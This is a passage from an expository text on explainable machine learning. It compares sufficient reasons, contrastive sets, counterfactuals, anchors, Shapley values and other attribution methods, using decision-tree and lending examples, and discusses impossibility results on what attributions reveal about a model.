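For the input (0,0,1,1), the tree tests x1, x2 and x4 and outputs 1. This path gives the rule "if x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 1, the output is 1". The rule is true but longer than necessary. The tree would also output 1 if x2 were 1, so x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 are enough.

Redundant tests like this are common. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a message. The tree predicts that the person will read a short follow-up message from a known author, after testing its length, thread and author. It makes the same prediction for short messages that start a new thread, so the length and author are enough to determine the prediction. Izza and colleagues found redundant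 tests in trees from many textbooks and papers, trees produced by several learning programs, and even trees optimised to be small. They also proved that there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the shortest explanation.

They conclude that decision trees do not deserve their reputation for being interpretable, if interpretable means having short explanations. That is a little harsh, since the path still correctly describes what the tree did. But a doctor who reads the whole path may spend time on a symptom that made no difference to the tree's decision.

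### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Let f be the model and x the input. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every input x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed. (Many papers call it an abductive explanation.) A set of features Y can change the decision if

for some input x′: x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

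A contrastive set is a smallest set of features for which changing only those features can change the decision. In the definitions of both contrastive sets and sufficient reasons, "smallest" means that no feature can be left out, so two sufficient reasons for the same decision may contain different numbers of features.

For the input (0,0,1,1), the sufficient reasons are {x1, x4} and {x3, x4}. The second includes x3, which the path never tested, but it is sufficient because the tree outputs 1 whichever branch it takes at x1 when x3 and x4 are both 1. The contrastive sets are {x4}, since (0,0,1,0) gives 0, and {x1, x3}, since (1,0,0,1) gives 0. Feature x2 appears in none of these sets, so it is irrelevant to this decision, although its Shapley value can still be nonzero. It matters for some other inputs, since changing x2 from 0 to 1 in (0,0,1,0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

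A sufficient reason has to include at least one feature from every contrastive set. If it left out both x1 and x3, for example, changing them could flip the decision. So it must contain x4 and either x1 or x3, which gives exactly the two reasons above. In the same way, each contrastive set contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Because of this relationship, called hitting-set duality, a program with a full list of either the sufficient reasons or the contrastive sets can work out the other list without going back to the model.

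The contrastive sets in a tree come from the paths that lead to a different output. Two paths here lead to 0. One requires x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, and the input differs from it on both features. The other requires x1, x2 and x4 all to be 0, and the input differs from it only on x4. A sufficient reason has to rule out both paths.

A contrastive set lists the features to change to flip a decision, but not their new values. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, describe a decision tree that classes an overweight patient aged 55 or over with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. Weight and blood type form a contrastive set because changing them to normal weight and type O flips the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not. Sufficient reasons can also be needlessly narrow. The patient's age and blood type A are enough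 for the decision, but type B would give the same result, so Ji and Darwiche also compute broader reasons that list all such values.

### Counterfactuals that cover more than one input

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) combine the two kinds of set in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They find a changed input that gets a different decision, then find a sufficient reason for the new decision. In the example tree, changing x4 to 0 gives (0,0,1,0). The output is then 0 for any value of x3, as long as x1 and x2 stay at 0.

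This would help the loan applicant whose income might fall while she pays off £3,000, because the explanation also lists the features that must stay the same, and the rest can vary. In tests on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees, an average of 58% of the features could take any value. For small neural networks the figure was 22%, even after the researchers chose changed inputs further from the decision boundary.

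They also tried listing every nearest counterfactual, meaning those that change the fewest features. For 428 of 3,755 decisions by boosted trees, the program had not finished after five minutes. Among the decisions where it finished, half had 19 or more nearest counterfactuals, and one had 17,697. The full list can therefore be far too long to read, although Fokkema and colleagues suggest showing people all the directions that work.

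### Finding a reason by deletion

To find one sufficient reason, a program can start with the whole input and remove whatever it doesn't need:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, and use a solver to check whether any values of the free features would change the decision.
3. If some would, fix that feature again and keep it. If none would, leave it free.
4. Repeat for each of the other features. The ones that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

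The program needs to check each feature only once, so 30 features take 30 checks. Freeing more features can only make the decision easier to change, so a feature that the program had to keep early on will still be needed at the end.

The result depends on the order in which the program tries removing features. For (0,0,1,1), a program that tries removing x1 first ends up with {x3, x4}, and one that tries removing x3 first ends up with {x1, x4}. A user who sees only one of these results might wrongly conclude that the missing feature played no part. Showing every reason is not always possible, because the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding the reason with the fewest features is also much harder than finding one from which nothing can be removed, even for a single tree.

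The check in step 2 has to cover every combination of the free features, including combinations that nobody has ever had. A solver can do this without trying them one by one. Marques-Silva (2024) lists the standard kinds of solver in *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true/false values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. For a forest of three trees that vote, the formula describes each tree and requires at least two votes for the other class. If the formula has no solution when the fixed features keep their values, the decision cannot change.

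A mixed-integer solver does the same for linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The solver gives each unit a yes/no variable that records which case applies.

### How far the computation scales

A single decision tree does not need a general solver. The program walks down the tree, following both branches wherever the feature is free, and looks for a leaf with a different decision. Izza and colleagues show that the total time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features, and they describe it as negligible in practice.

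In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva also lists naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic models (whose output never falls when a feature rises) among those with polynomial-time methods. Random forests and boosted trees are hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. Neural networks are also hard, and he says methods for them have only "some practical scalability".

Ignatiev and colleagues timed explanations on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) timed them for networks that classify images, including handwritten digits. The table gives the average time to explain one decision.

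| Model | Size | Changes covered by the proof | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 50 trees per class | Any value of the free features | 1.5 seconds |
| Small network, tabular data | 273 to 1,121 parameters | Any value from 0 to 1, after scaling | 0.24 seconds |
| Small network, digits | 20 ReLU units | Up to 0.1 per pixel | 21 seconds |
| Larger network, digits | 100 ReLU units | Up to 0.2 per pixel | 48 seconds |
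| Convolutional network, digits | About 25,000 ReLU units | Up to 0.25 per pixel | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional network, digits | About 230,000 ReLU units | Up to 0.25 per pixel | 74 minutes |

All 3,755 explanations of the boosted trees finished within the five-minute limit, and so did those of the small tabular networks. On the same datasets, however, a sufficient reason contained an average of 9.0 features for the boosted trees and 19.7 for the networks. A rule with 20 conditions may be correct, but it applies to few other people and is hard to understand.

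The guarantee for the image results is weaker because it covers only small changes to the other features, rather than every value they could take. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the free pixels may change only by the amount in the third column. A proof for changes of up to 0.25 therefore does not cover a black pixel turning white.

The solver also runs out of time on larger networks. If it can't determine whether freeing a pixel is safe, the program keeps that pixel fixed. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. With the standard method, explaining one image took about four hours on the largest digit network, and the explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels. The solver had not found a changed image with a different decision for any of those pixels, so nobody could tell which ones were necessary.

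De Palma and colleagues reduced the time to 74 minutes by letting the undecided pixels vary along with the free ones while they tested the rest, which makes a change of decision easier to find. On average, this method identified 207 pixels that could flip the decision together with the others, and left 249 undecided. These averages come from only three images, and an explanation that covers more than half the picture is still not very useful.

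Other methods make the search faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and adds detail only when a proof fails, which cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets. *FAME* (2026) discards irrelevant pixels in groups and finds explanations close to the minimum size. It also works on a small residual network for colour photographs, for which exact methods are currently infeasible. For random forests, Ji and Darwiche convert the whole forest into a logical circuit. The conversion takes a lot of computation, but the program can then list all the sufficient reasons for a decision instead of just one.

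Even so, De Palma and colleagues describe their largest networks, with around 17 million parameters, as small compared with those used in many real applications. Those networks also came from earlier work on training methods that make proofs easier.

### What a proof covers

A proof over all inputs holds even for inputs that don't appear in the data. Model C from the lending example requires both a permanent job (x1) and an account (x2). For a refused applicant at (0,0), x1 = 0 is a sufficient reason, because C refuses everyone without a permanent job. The bank has never had an applicant at (0,1), but a manager who reads this explanation knows that C would refuse one.

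The proof is only about the model. It doesn't show that people without permanent jobs are less likely to repay a loan, and it no longer applies once the bank retrains the model. The rule that C refuses everyone without a permanent job also gives the manager no information about what C does with people who have one.

A proof about "all inputs" covers only the inputs the analyst has allowed. For their tabular networks, Ignatiev and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and let the solver search that whole range. The proofs cover every combination of values within the range, including unusual ones, but not values outside it, such as an income above the scale's maximum.

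### Limiting the inputs that count

Requiring an explanation to cover every possible input can make it longer, because it must account for combinations of features that no real applicant has. For an applicant at (1,1), model C's only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, because C would refuse an applicant at (1,0) or (0,1). If only inputs with x1 = x2 count, as in the bank's records, either feature is enough, because fixing either one at 1 leaves (1,1) as the only possible input.

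| Model | Sufficient reasons, all inputs | Contrastive sets, all inputs | Sufficient reasons, only x1 = x2 | Contrastive sets, only x1 = x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: job only | {x1} | {x1} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| B: account only | {x2} | {x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| C: both needed | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |

The explanations over all inputs distinguish the three models, but the restricted explanations are the same for all three, as they were with conditional Shapley values. The restriction also makes having an account a sufficient reason for model A's decision, even though A does not use that feature. This is correct for every past applicant but would be wrong for an applicant with an account and no permanent job.

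To apply a restriction, the analyst adds it to the formula, and the solver excludes any input that breaks it. Izza and colleagues show that for decision trees, the computation still takes polynomial time if the restrictions are simple if-then rules, such as "if a patient is pregnant, then the patient is female". A reason that is sufficient over all inputs remains sufficient when restrictions rule some of them out, and it can sometimes be shortened.

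The reason a restriction is true therefore matters. If the records are accurate, no future patient will break the rule about pregnancy. But Ignatiev and colleagues note that some researchers extract restrictions automatically from data. A program that did this with the bank's records would find x1 = x2, a pattern that could disappear as soon as the bank advertises to people who bank elsewhere.

### Using only recorded inputs

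An analyst can narrow the inputs further by considering only a list whose predictions are already known. The list can be the training data or any set of queries to the model. Marques-Silva's 2026 talk describes this sample-based version, which needs no access to the model's internals.

In his example, the list has seven inputs with four features each, and the analyst wants to explain why (1,1,1,1) gets an output of 1. Four of the inputs get 0:

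| Recorded input with output 0 | Features that differ from (1,1,1,1) |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | x1, x2, x4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | x1, x2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | x1, x4 |

The first two rows contain more features than necessary, so the contrastive sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x4}. By duality, the sufficient reasons are {x1} and {x2, x4}. There are never more contrastive sets than records, and a program can find them all in polynomial time, however complicated the model is.

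The recorded inputs support {x1} much better than {x2, x4}. Three of them have x1 = 1, and all three get an output of 1. Only (1,1,1,1) itself has both x2 = 1 and x4 = 1, so {x2, x4} counts as sufficient only because the list has no other input that could contradict it. Exact matching caused the same problem for conditional Shapley values. If the woman who earns £28,000 is the only applicant with that income, her income alone counts as a sufficient reason for her refusal in the bank's records, even if the model ignores income. Reporting how many other records match each reason would expose this.

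### Anchors

Anchors relax the requirement in another way, by allowing exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had developed LIME, introduced them in 2018. The precision of a rule A is

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

where z is a randomly altered version of the input x. A sufficient reason has a precision of 100% however z is drawn, while an anchor only has to reach a target such as 95%. The program builds the rule by adding one condition at a time. At each step it samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, runs the model on them and keeps the most promising rules. Among those that reach the target, it prefers the one that covers the most inputs.

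Finding an anchor requires only queries to the model, so it works on models far too large for a solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes anchors as heuristic approximations of sufficient reasons. Ji and Darwiche point out that anchors have no formal guarantee of being sufficient, and Marques-Silva says they can be incorrect. An anchor's rule allows for some exceptions, so an exception does not by itself make the anchor wrong, but the percentage does not show where the exceptions are.

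The tree from the start of this section shows why that matters. Suppose the target is 85% and the program sets every feature outside the rule to 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (0,0,1,1), the rule "x3 = 1" has a precision of 7/8, or 87.5%. No other single condition meets the target, and "x4 = 1" reaches only 75%. The anchor therefore uses a feature that the path never tested and omits x4, which belongs to every sufficient reason. The rule fails only for (0,0,1,0), which differs from the input only in x4, so someone who relied on the anchor would be wrong about one of the inputs most similar to their own.

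The precision also depends on how the program draws z. For model C at (1,1), the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 50% if the program sets the account to 0 or 1 equally often. If it draws whole applicants from the bank's records, the precision is 100%, because every applicant in the records with a permanent job also has an account. The precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst reports which inputs the program sampled.

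## When explanations of the same decision disagree

Two methods can explain the same decision without calculation errors and still disagree about which feature mattered. Marques-Silva demonstrates this for Shapley values and sufficient reasons with a very small model, which he credits to Olivier Létoffé.

### A deciding feature with a score of zero

The model has two yes/no features and outputs a number. In the table, α can be any number except zero.

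| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Output if α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 − 6α | −2 |
| (0,1) | 1 + 2α | 2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1), the model outputs 1. It does so whenever x1 = 1, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason for this output. It is the only one, because the output can also be 1 + 2α when x2 = 1.

To calculate the Shapley values, let each absent feature be 0 or 1 equally often. The average outputs are:

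- neither feature known: (1 − 6α + 1 + 2α + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 − α
- only x1 = 1 known: (1 + 1)/2 = 1
- only x2 = 1 known: (1 + 2α + 1)/2 = 1 + α
- both known: 1

If x1 comes first, it changes the average from 1 − α to 1, a contribution of α. If it comes second, it changes the average from 1 + α to 1, a contribution of −α. Its Shapley value is the mean of these contributions, 0. Feature x2 contributes 2α if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is α. All the credit therefore goes to x2, even though x1 is the feature that fixes the output.

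The model's builder can give x2 any score by choosing α, which affects only the outputs at (0,0) and (0,1). Marques-Silva has similar examples in which the output changes smoothly, so the abrupt jumps in this example are not the cause. The zero score does depend on the rule for absent features. If the records contain only (0,0) and (1,1), in equal numbers, filling in absent features conditionally gives each feature a score of 3α/2.

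### How often this happens

Marques-Silva reports how many of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four yes/no features have each problem in the table. Each function assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each of the 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 decisions in total. A function counts as having a problem if the problem occurs for at least one input. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise.

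| Problem | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has zero | 2,592 | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1,248 | 1.90% |

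"Larger" and "largest" here refer to absolute values. The decision tree from the last section is one of the 61.72%. For the input (0,0,1,1), the irrelevant feature x2 has a Shapley value of −1/12, while the relevant feature x1 has a value of 1/24, which is half the size.

The 99.67% figure sounds worse than it is, because a function counts if it has even one small nonzero score anywhere in its 16 decisions. The most serious problem, in the last row, affects 1,664 decisions, or about one in 630. The count also weights all 65,536 functions equally, although most look like random noise, unlike a trained model. It shows that the problem isn't limited to a few contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in real models.

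### The case for Shapley values

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they divide up the gap between this prediction and the average one, while a sufficient reason describes what fixes the prediction. In the two-feature model, learning that x1 = 1 rules out both an unusually low output and an unusually high one. This raises the expected output by α if x2 is still unknown and lowers it by α if x2 = 1 is known, so the two effects cancel and x1 scores zero. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero to a feature that adds nothing to any group, but a feature with a score of zero may still add something to some groups.

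Nonzero scores for irrelevant features can make sense in the same way. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, the model outputs 1 if at least one of four features is 1. For the input (0,0,0,1), the only sufficient reason is x4, and he calls the other three features "absolutely unimportant". If each absent feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, x4 has a Shapley value of about 0.23 and the others have about −0.06 each. The negative scores are reasonable because, when x4 is unknown, learning that x1 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely.

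The critics partly accept this. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that importance based on sufficient reasons and importance based on Shapley values "cannot in general be related". Sarpong and Commey go further in their survey, arguing that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

The critics mainly object to how people use the scores. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a large score on a feature that played no part in the prediction will lead decision-makers to consider that feature. Marques-Silva also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in 2010 that the scores would reflect any effect the features had on the output. The two-feature model disproves this, since x1 affects the output but scores zero. The scores are still correct as shares of a gap, but a reader can't safely conclude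 that a feature with a zero score didn't matter or that the feature with the top score decided the prediction.

### Changing the value function

Marques-Silva and his co-authors want to keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. They first tried replacing the model's output with 1 where it matches the prediction being explained and 0 where it doesn't, then averaging as before. In the two-feature model, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. But it doesn't help with yes/no models, because if the decision being explained is a 1, the replacement numbers are the same as the original outputs.

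Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore proposed nuSHAP, which uses

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit only when adding it makes the group sufficient. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used a similar rule in 1954 to measure voting power, giving a voter credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the decision tree, a sufficient group needs x4 and either x1 or x3, just as a pair in the glove game needs the left glove and either of the right ones. The scores are therefore the same as in that game: 2/3 for x4, 1/6 each for x1 and x3, and 0 for x2.

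Checking whether a group is sufficient is difficult. A solver could prove it, but calculating the scores requires far too many checks for that to be practical with a complex model. nuSHAP therefore uses the sample-based version from the last section, which checks only a list of inputs with known outputs. It estimates the scores from enough random orders of arrival that each estimate has a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact score for that list.

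Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, giving both the same sampled inputs. The overlap measure in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the top three features.

| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap of rankings | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Spam email | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
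| Census income | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| COIL 2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But the comparison shows only that the two rankings differ, as expected when they measure different things. The times may also make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it reused inputs that SHAP had already collected.

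The paper's claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead is too strong, because the guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. If the list is the bank's past records, for example, having an account counts as a sufficient reason for model A to lend to an applicant at (1,1). Each feature then gets a score of 1/2, including the account, which model A does not use. The paper acknowledges the general problem and calls such explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

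nuSHAP also discards information. Its scores are never negative and add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. In July 2026 Marques-Silva described the program as "still a prototype".

### Disagreement between attribution methods

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. All but one thought that score sizes could not be compared across methods. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

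The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Rank agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that have the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement is the share that have the same sign. The linear lending model shows how low these can be when nobody has made a mistake. For the woman who earns £28,000, three methods give:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job | Order by size |
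|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.02 | debt, years, income |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +0.28 | −0.45 | +0.02 | debt, income, years |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | debt, years, income |

Between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, rank agreement is 1/3 and sign agreement is 2/3. All three rows are still correct, because the gradient gives the effect of one more unit, while the other two methods each compare her with a different baseline. The sign for years in the job changes here only because the comparison does, although one data scientist told Krishna and colleagues that opposite signs for a bankruptcy were "a clear disagreement". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that in neural networks, too, a feature that matters with one baseline can become irrelevant with another.

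Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The lending table has the same split, between the effect of one more unit and the total effect relative to a baseline. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001.

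In a follow-up study, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent studies have found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The correlation between the two rankings of the shared features was 0.43 and not statistically significant, though with only eight features the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

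da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared five ways of highlighting the parts of a tissue image that led a network to detect cancer. He measured how well each map overlapped with the tumour regions that pathologists had marked, and how far the network's confidence fell in a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first.

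| Method | Overlap with pathologists' marks (best network) | Fall in confidence (average of three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

GradCAM++ came first on one test and SHAP on the other. The pathologists' marks show where the tumour is, but the network may have used other parts of the image. A map could match the marks perfectly even if the network was relying on a stain at the edge of the slide. The deletion test measures how the network responds, but it relies on images unlike those the network was trained on. da Silva notes that neither test shows whether the maps help pathologists, which would require a study with pathologists reading them.

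Some disagreements come from the models rather than the explanation methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the explanations of different models that made the same prediction for the same input. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of explanations differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. On census data, an auditor might find sex among the top three features of a logistic regression but not of a boosted-tree model that made the same prediction. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model.

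### Telling an error from a different question

Random sampling is the easiest source of error to detect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) runs SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same input with different random seeds. It counts a change in a feature's score as large only if the change exceeds 95% of the differences that reseeding alone produces. If two methods differ by less than their own results vary between runs, the difference may be noise.

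If two programs calculate Shapley values for the same model, with the same records and the same rule for absent features, any difference beyond sampling noise means that at least one is wrong. Marques-Silva reports that earlier experiments found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. The software could have a serious error, but part of the gap may come from different rules for absent features, because his exact values treat every possible input as equally likely, while the software draws on whatever records the user supplies.

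Explanations can also contradict each other outright if they contain claims about the same inputs. Suppose that, according to one explanation, the woman's debt and her one year in the job are sufficient for refusal at any income, but according to a counterfactual, she would get the loan with an income of £43,000. At least one of these is false, and the bank can find out which by running the model once at that income. Attribution scores seldom allow such a test. Both "x1 has a score of zero" and "x1 alone fixes the output" are true of the two-feature model, although they sound contradictory.

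Several methods can agree on a misleading explanation. Da Silva suggests treating a region of a tissue image as high-confidence if at least two of three methods highlight it. This would filter out some quirks of individual methods, but not a shared weakness. For model A at (1,1), conditional Shapley values, the nearest counterfactual in the records and sufficient reasons over recorded inputs all treat the job and the account alike, although model A never uses the account. They agree because all three leave out the inputs that would show the difference.

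## What an explanation reveals about other inputs

The woman who scored 0.35 wants to know what would happen if she paid off some of her debt. Her explanation gives debt a score of −0.15, which she takes to mean that owing less would help. Günther and colleagues point out that a doctor may read a patient's scores the same way, as a guide to how treating the highlighted symptom would affect the patient. Both are using an explanation of one input to predict the model's output on another. Two groups of researchers have studied when such predictions are justified and found that, for complicated models, they usually aren't.

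### Three models with the same scores

Suppose equal numbers of past applicants owed £0, £3,000, £6,000, £9,000 and £12,000. Three lending models treat income and time in the job identically but debt differently. The table shows the score each model would give the woman at each level of debt (the figures are invented).

| Her debt | £0 | £3,000 | £6,000 | £9,000 | £12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
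| Model D | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Model E | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Model F | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Model D is the linear model from earlier sections. Model E penalises medium-sized debts most, and model F's penalty stops growing at £6,000. All three are additive, so the Shapley value for debt is her score at £9,000 minus the average of the row. This is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 for each model, and her other two Shapley values also match across the models. Yet if she pays off £3,000, model D approves the loan, model E lowers her score to 0.20, and model F doesn't change it.

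*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction being explained and a baseline or average prediction. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

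The problem comes from the average, which is the same for models D and E because E's lower scores at £3,000 and £6,000 are offset by higher scores at £0 and £12,000. Integrated Gradients can give the same attribution to models that differ even more. With a baseline of zero, its attribution for debt in an additive model depends only on the outputs at £0 and £9,000. If model E scored 0.80 at £0 instead of 0.95, all three models would get an attribution of −0.45 for debt, regardless of their outputs between those two amounts.

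### No better than a coin toss

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know whether paying off £3,000 would raise the woman's score rather than lower it. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule to them, such as "answer yes if debt's attribution score is negative". Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

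Someone who ignores the explanation and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. By the theorem, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can achieve a total above 1. Models D and E show why. They produce identical scores, so any rule answers yes to both with the same probability p. It is then right about D with probability p and about E with probability 1 − p.

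The theorem's condition on the class of models is mild, and neural networks easily meet it. The theorem covers two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where the user asks which way to change a feature. The other is looking for spurious features, where the user asks whether the model responds to a feature at all near this input. Model F gives debt a score of −0.15, although changing her debt by up to £3,000 in either direction would make no difference.

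Model E is an odd lending policy, and a worst-case theorem might apply only to models that nobody would train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also proved an average-case result and ran experiments. There too, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guessing for these questions. This evidence matters more in practice than the worst case does. The average-case result depends on which models one counts.

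If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores do correctly predict the effect of changing an input. The woman owes £3,000 more than the average applicant and her score for debt is −0.15, so each extra £1,000 of debt must lower the model's output by 0.05. The user can also safely predict the effect of a very small change, but from the gradient rather than from SHAP. How small the change has to be depends on how quickly the gradient varies, which its value at one point doesn't show.

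### Querying the model instead

Running any of the three models once with a debt of £6,000 answers the question, since the outputs are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.35. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach because repeated queries can answer a precisely stated question better than many complicated attribution methods.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change. Trying ten values of debt takes ten queries, but trying every combination of ten values for each of ten features takes 10 billion. Direct queries therefore suit questions such as "What if she paid off £3,000?" better than "Is there any mix of small changes that would hurt her?" The applicant usually can't query the bank's model and has to rely on whatever explanation the bank provides.

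### Which models an explanation rules out

Someone might hope that SHAP scores answer some other question, even if they can't answer this one. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation supports any reliable conclusion about other inputs. They start with a class of models F, which contains every model that the reader considers possible. The reader then learns the prediction for an input x₀, and after that the explanation. Each step can shrink the class:

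F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the explanation at x₀ would also be correct

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, but this is a very weak requirement. A decision tree's output is flat except at its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. If the woman gets a gradient of zero, she can rule out trees with a cut at exactly £9,000. A tree with a cut at £8,999.99 is still possible, and it treats practically everybody the same way as one with a cut at £9,000.

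The definition of informative is stricter. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and consider all the combinations of outputs that the models in each class could produce on it. The explanation is informative if

P( F_explain can produce fewer combinations on S than F_predict ) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern of behaviour that the prediction alone allowed.

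The result depends on where the sample comes from. Suppose the manager knows that the bank uses model A, B or C, and the interventional Shapley values for an applicant at (1,1) are 1/2 for the job and 0 for the account. Only model A gives these values. If the sample comes from the bank's records, this explanation is uninformative, because all three models agree on (0,0) and (1,1). If the sample might also include applicants at (1,0), the explanation is informative, because only A lends to them.

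What an explanation reveals about other inputs depends just as much on what the reader already knows. A gradient and a prediction together determine a linear model, but the gradient adds nothing if the reader already knows every coefficient.

### Keeping the explanation and changing the behaviour

To show that a gradient is uninformative, Günther and colleagues build a model that has the right explanation and whatever behaviour one likes elsewhere:

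1. Take any model g that makes the same prediction as f at x₀, however much it differs elsewhere, and any finite sample of other inputs.
2. If the features are continuous, no sampled input is exactly equal to x₀, so there is a small gap around x₀ that contains none of them.
3. Inside the gap, reshape g so that it matches f very close to x₀, and blend it smoothly back into the original g before the edge of the gap.

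The reshaped model has the same prediction and gradient as f at x₀, but the same outputs as g on the whole sample. Since g could be any model with f's prediction at x₀, knowing the gradient as well doesn't narrow down f's outputs on that sample.

This works for differentiable functions in general and for polynomials of unlimited degree. Capping the steepness doesn't help, because the slope can still change suddenly. The proof for this case adds a very small, very rapid ripple around x₀. Gradients are uninformative even if the reader knows that the function stays within a tiny distance of some straight line, because the gradient may come from a ripple instead of the line. Here, too, direct queries do better, because two of them, far apart, would reveal the slope of the line almost exactly.

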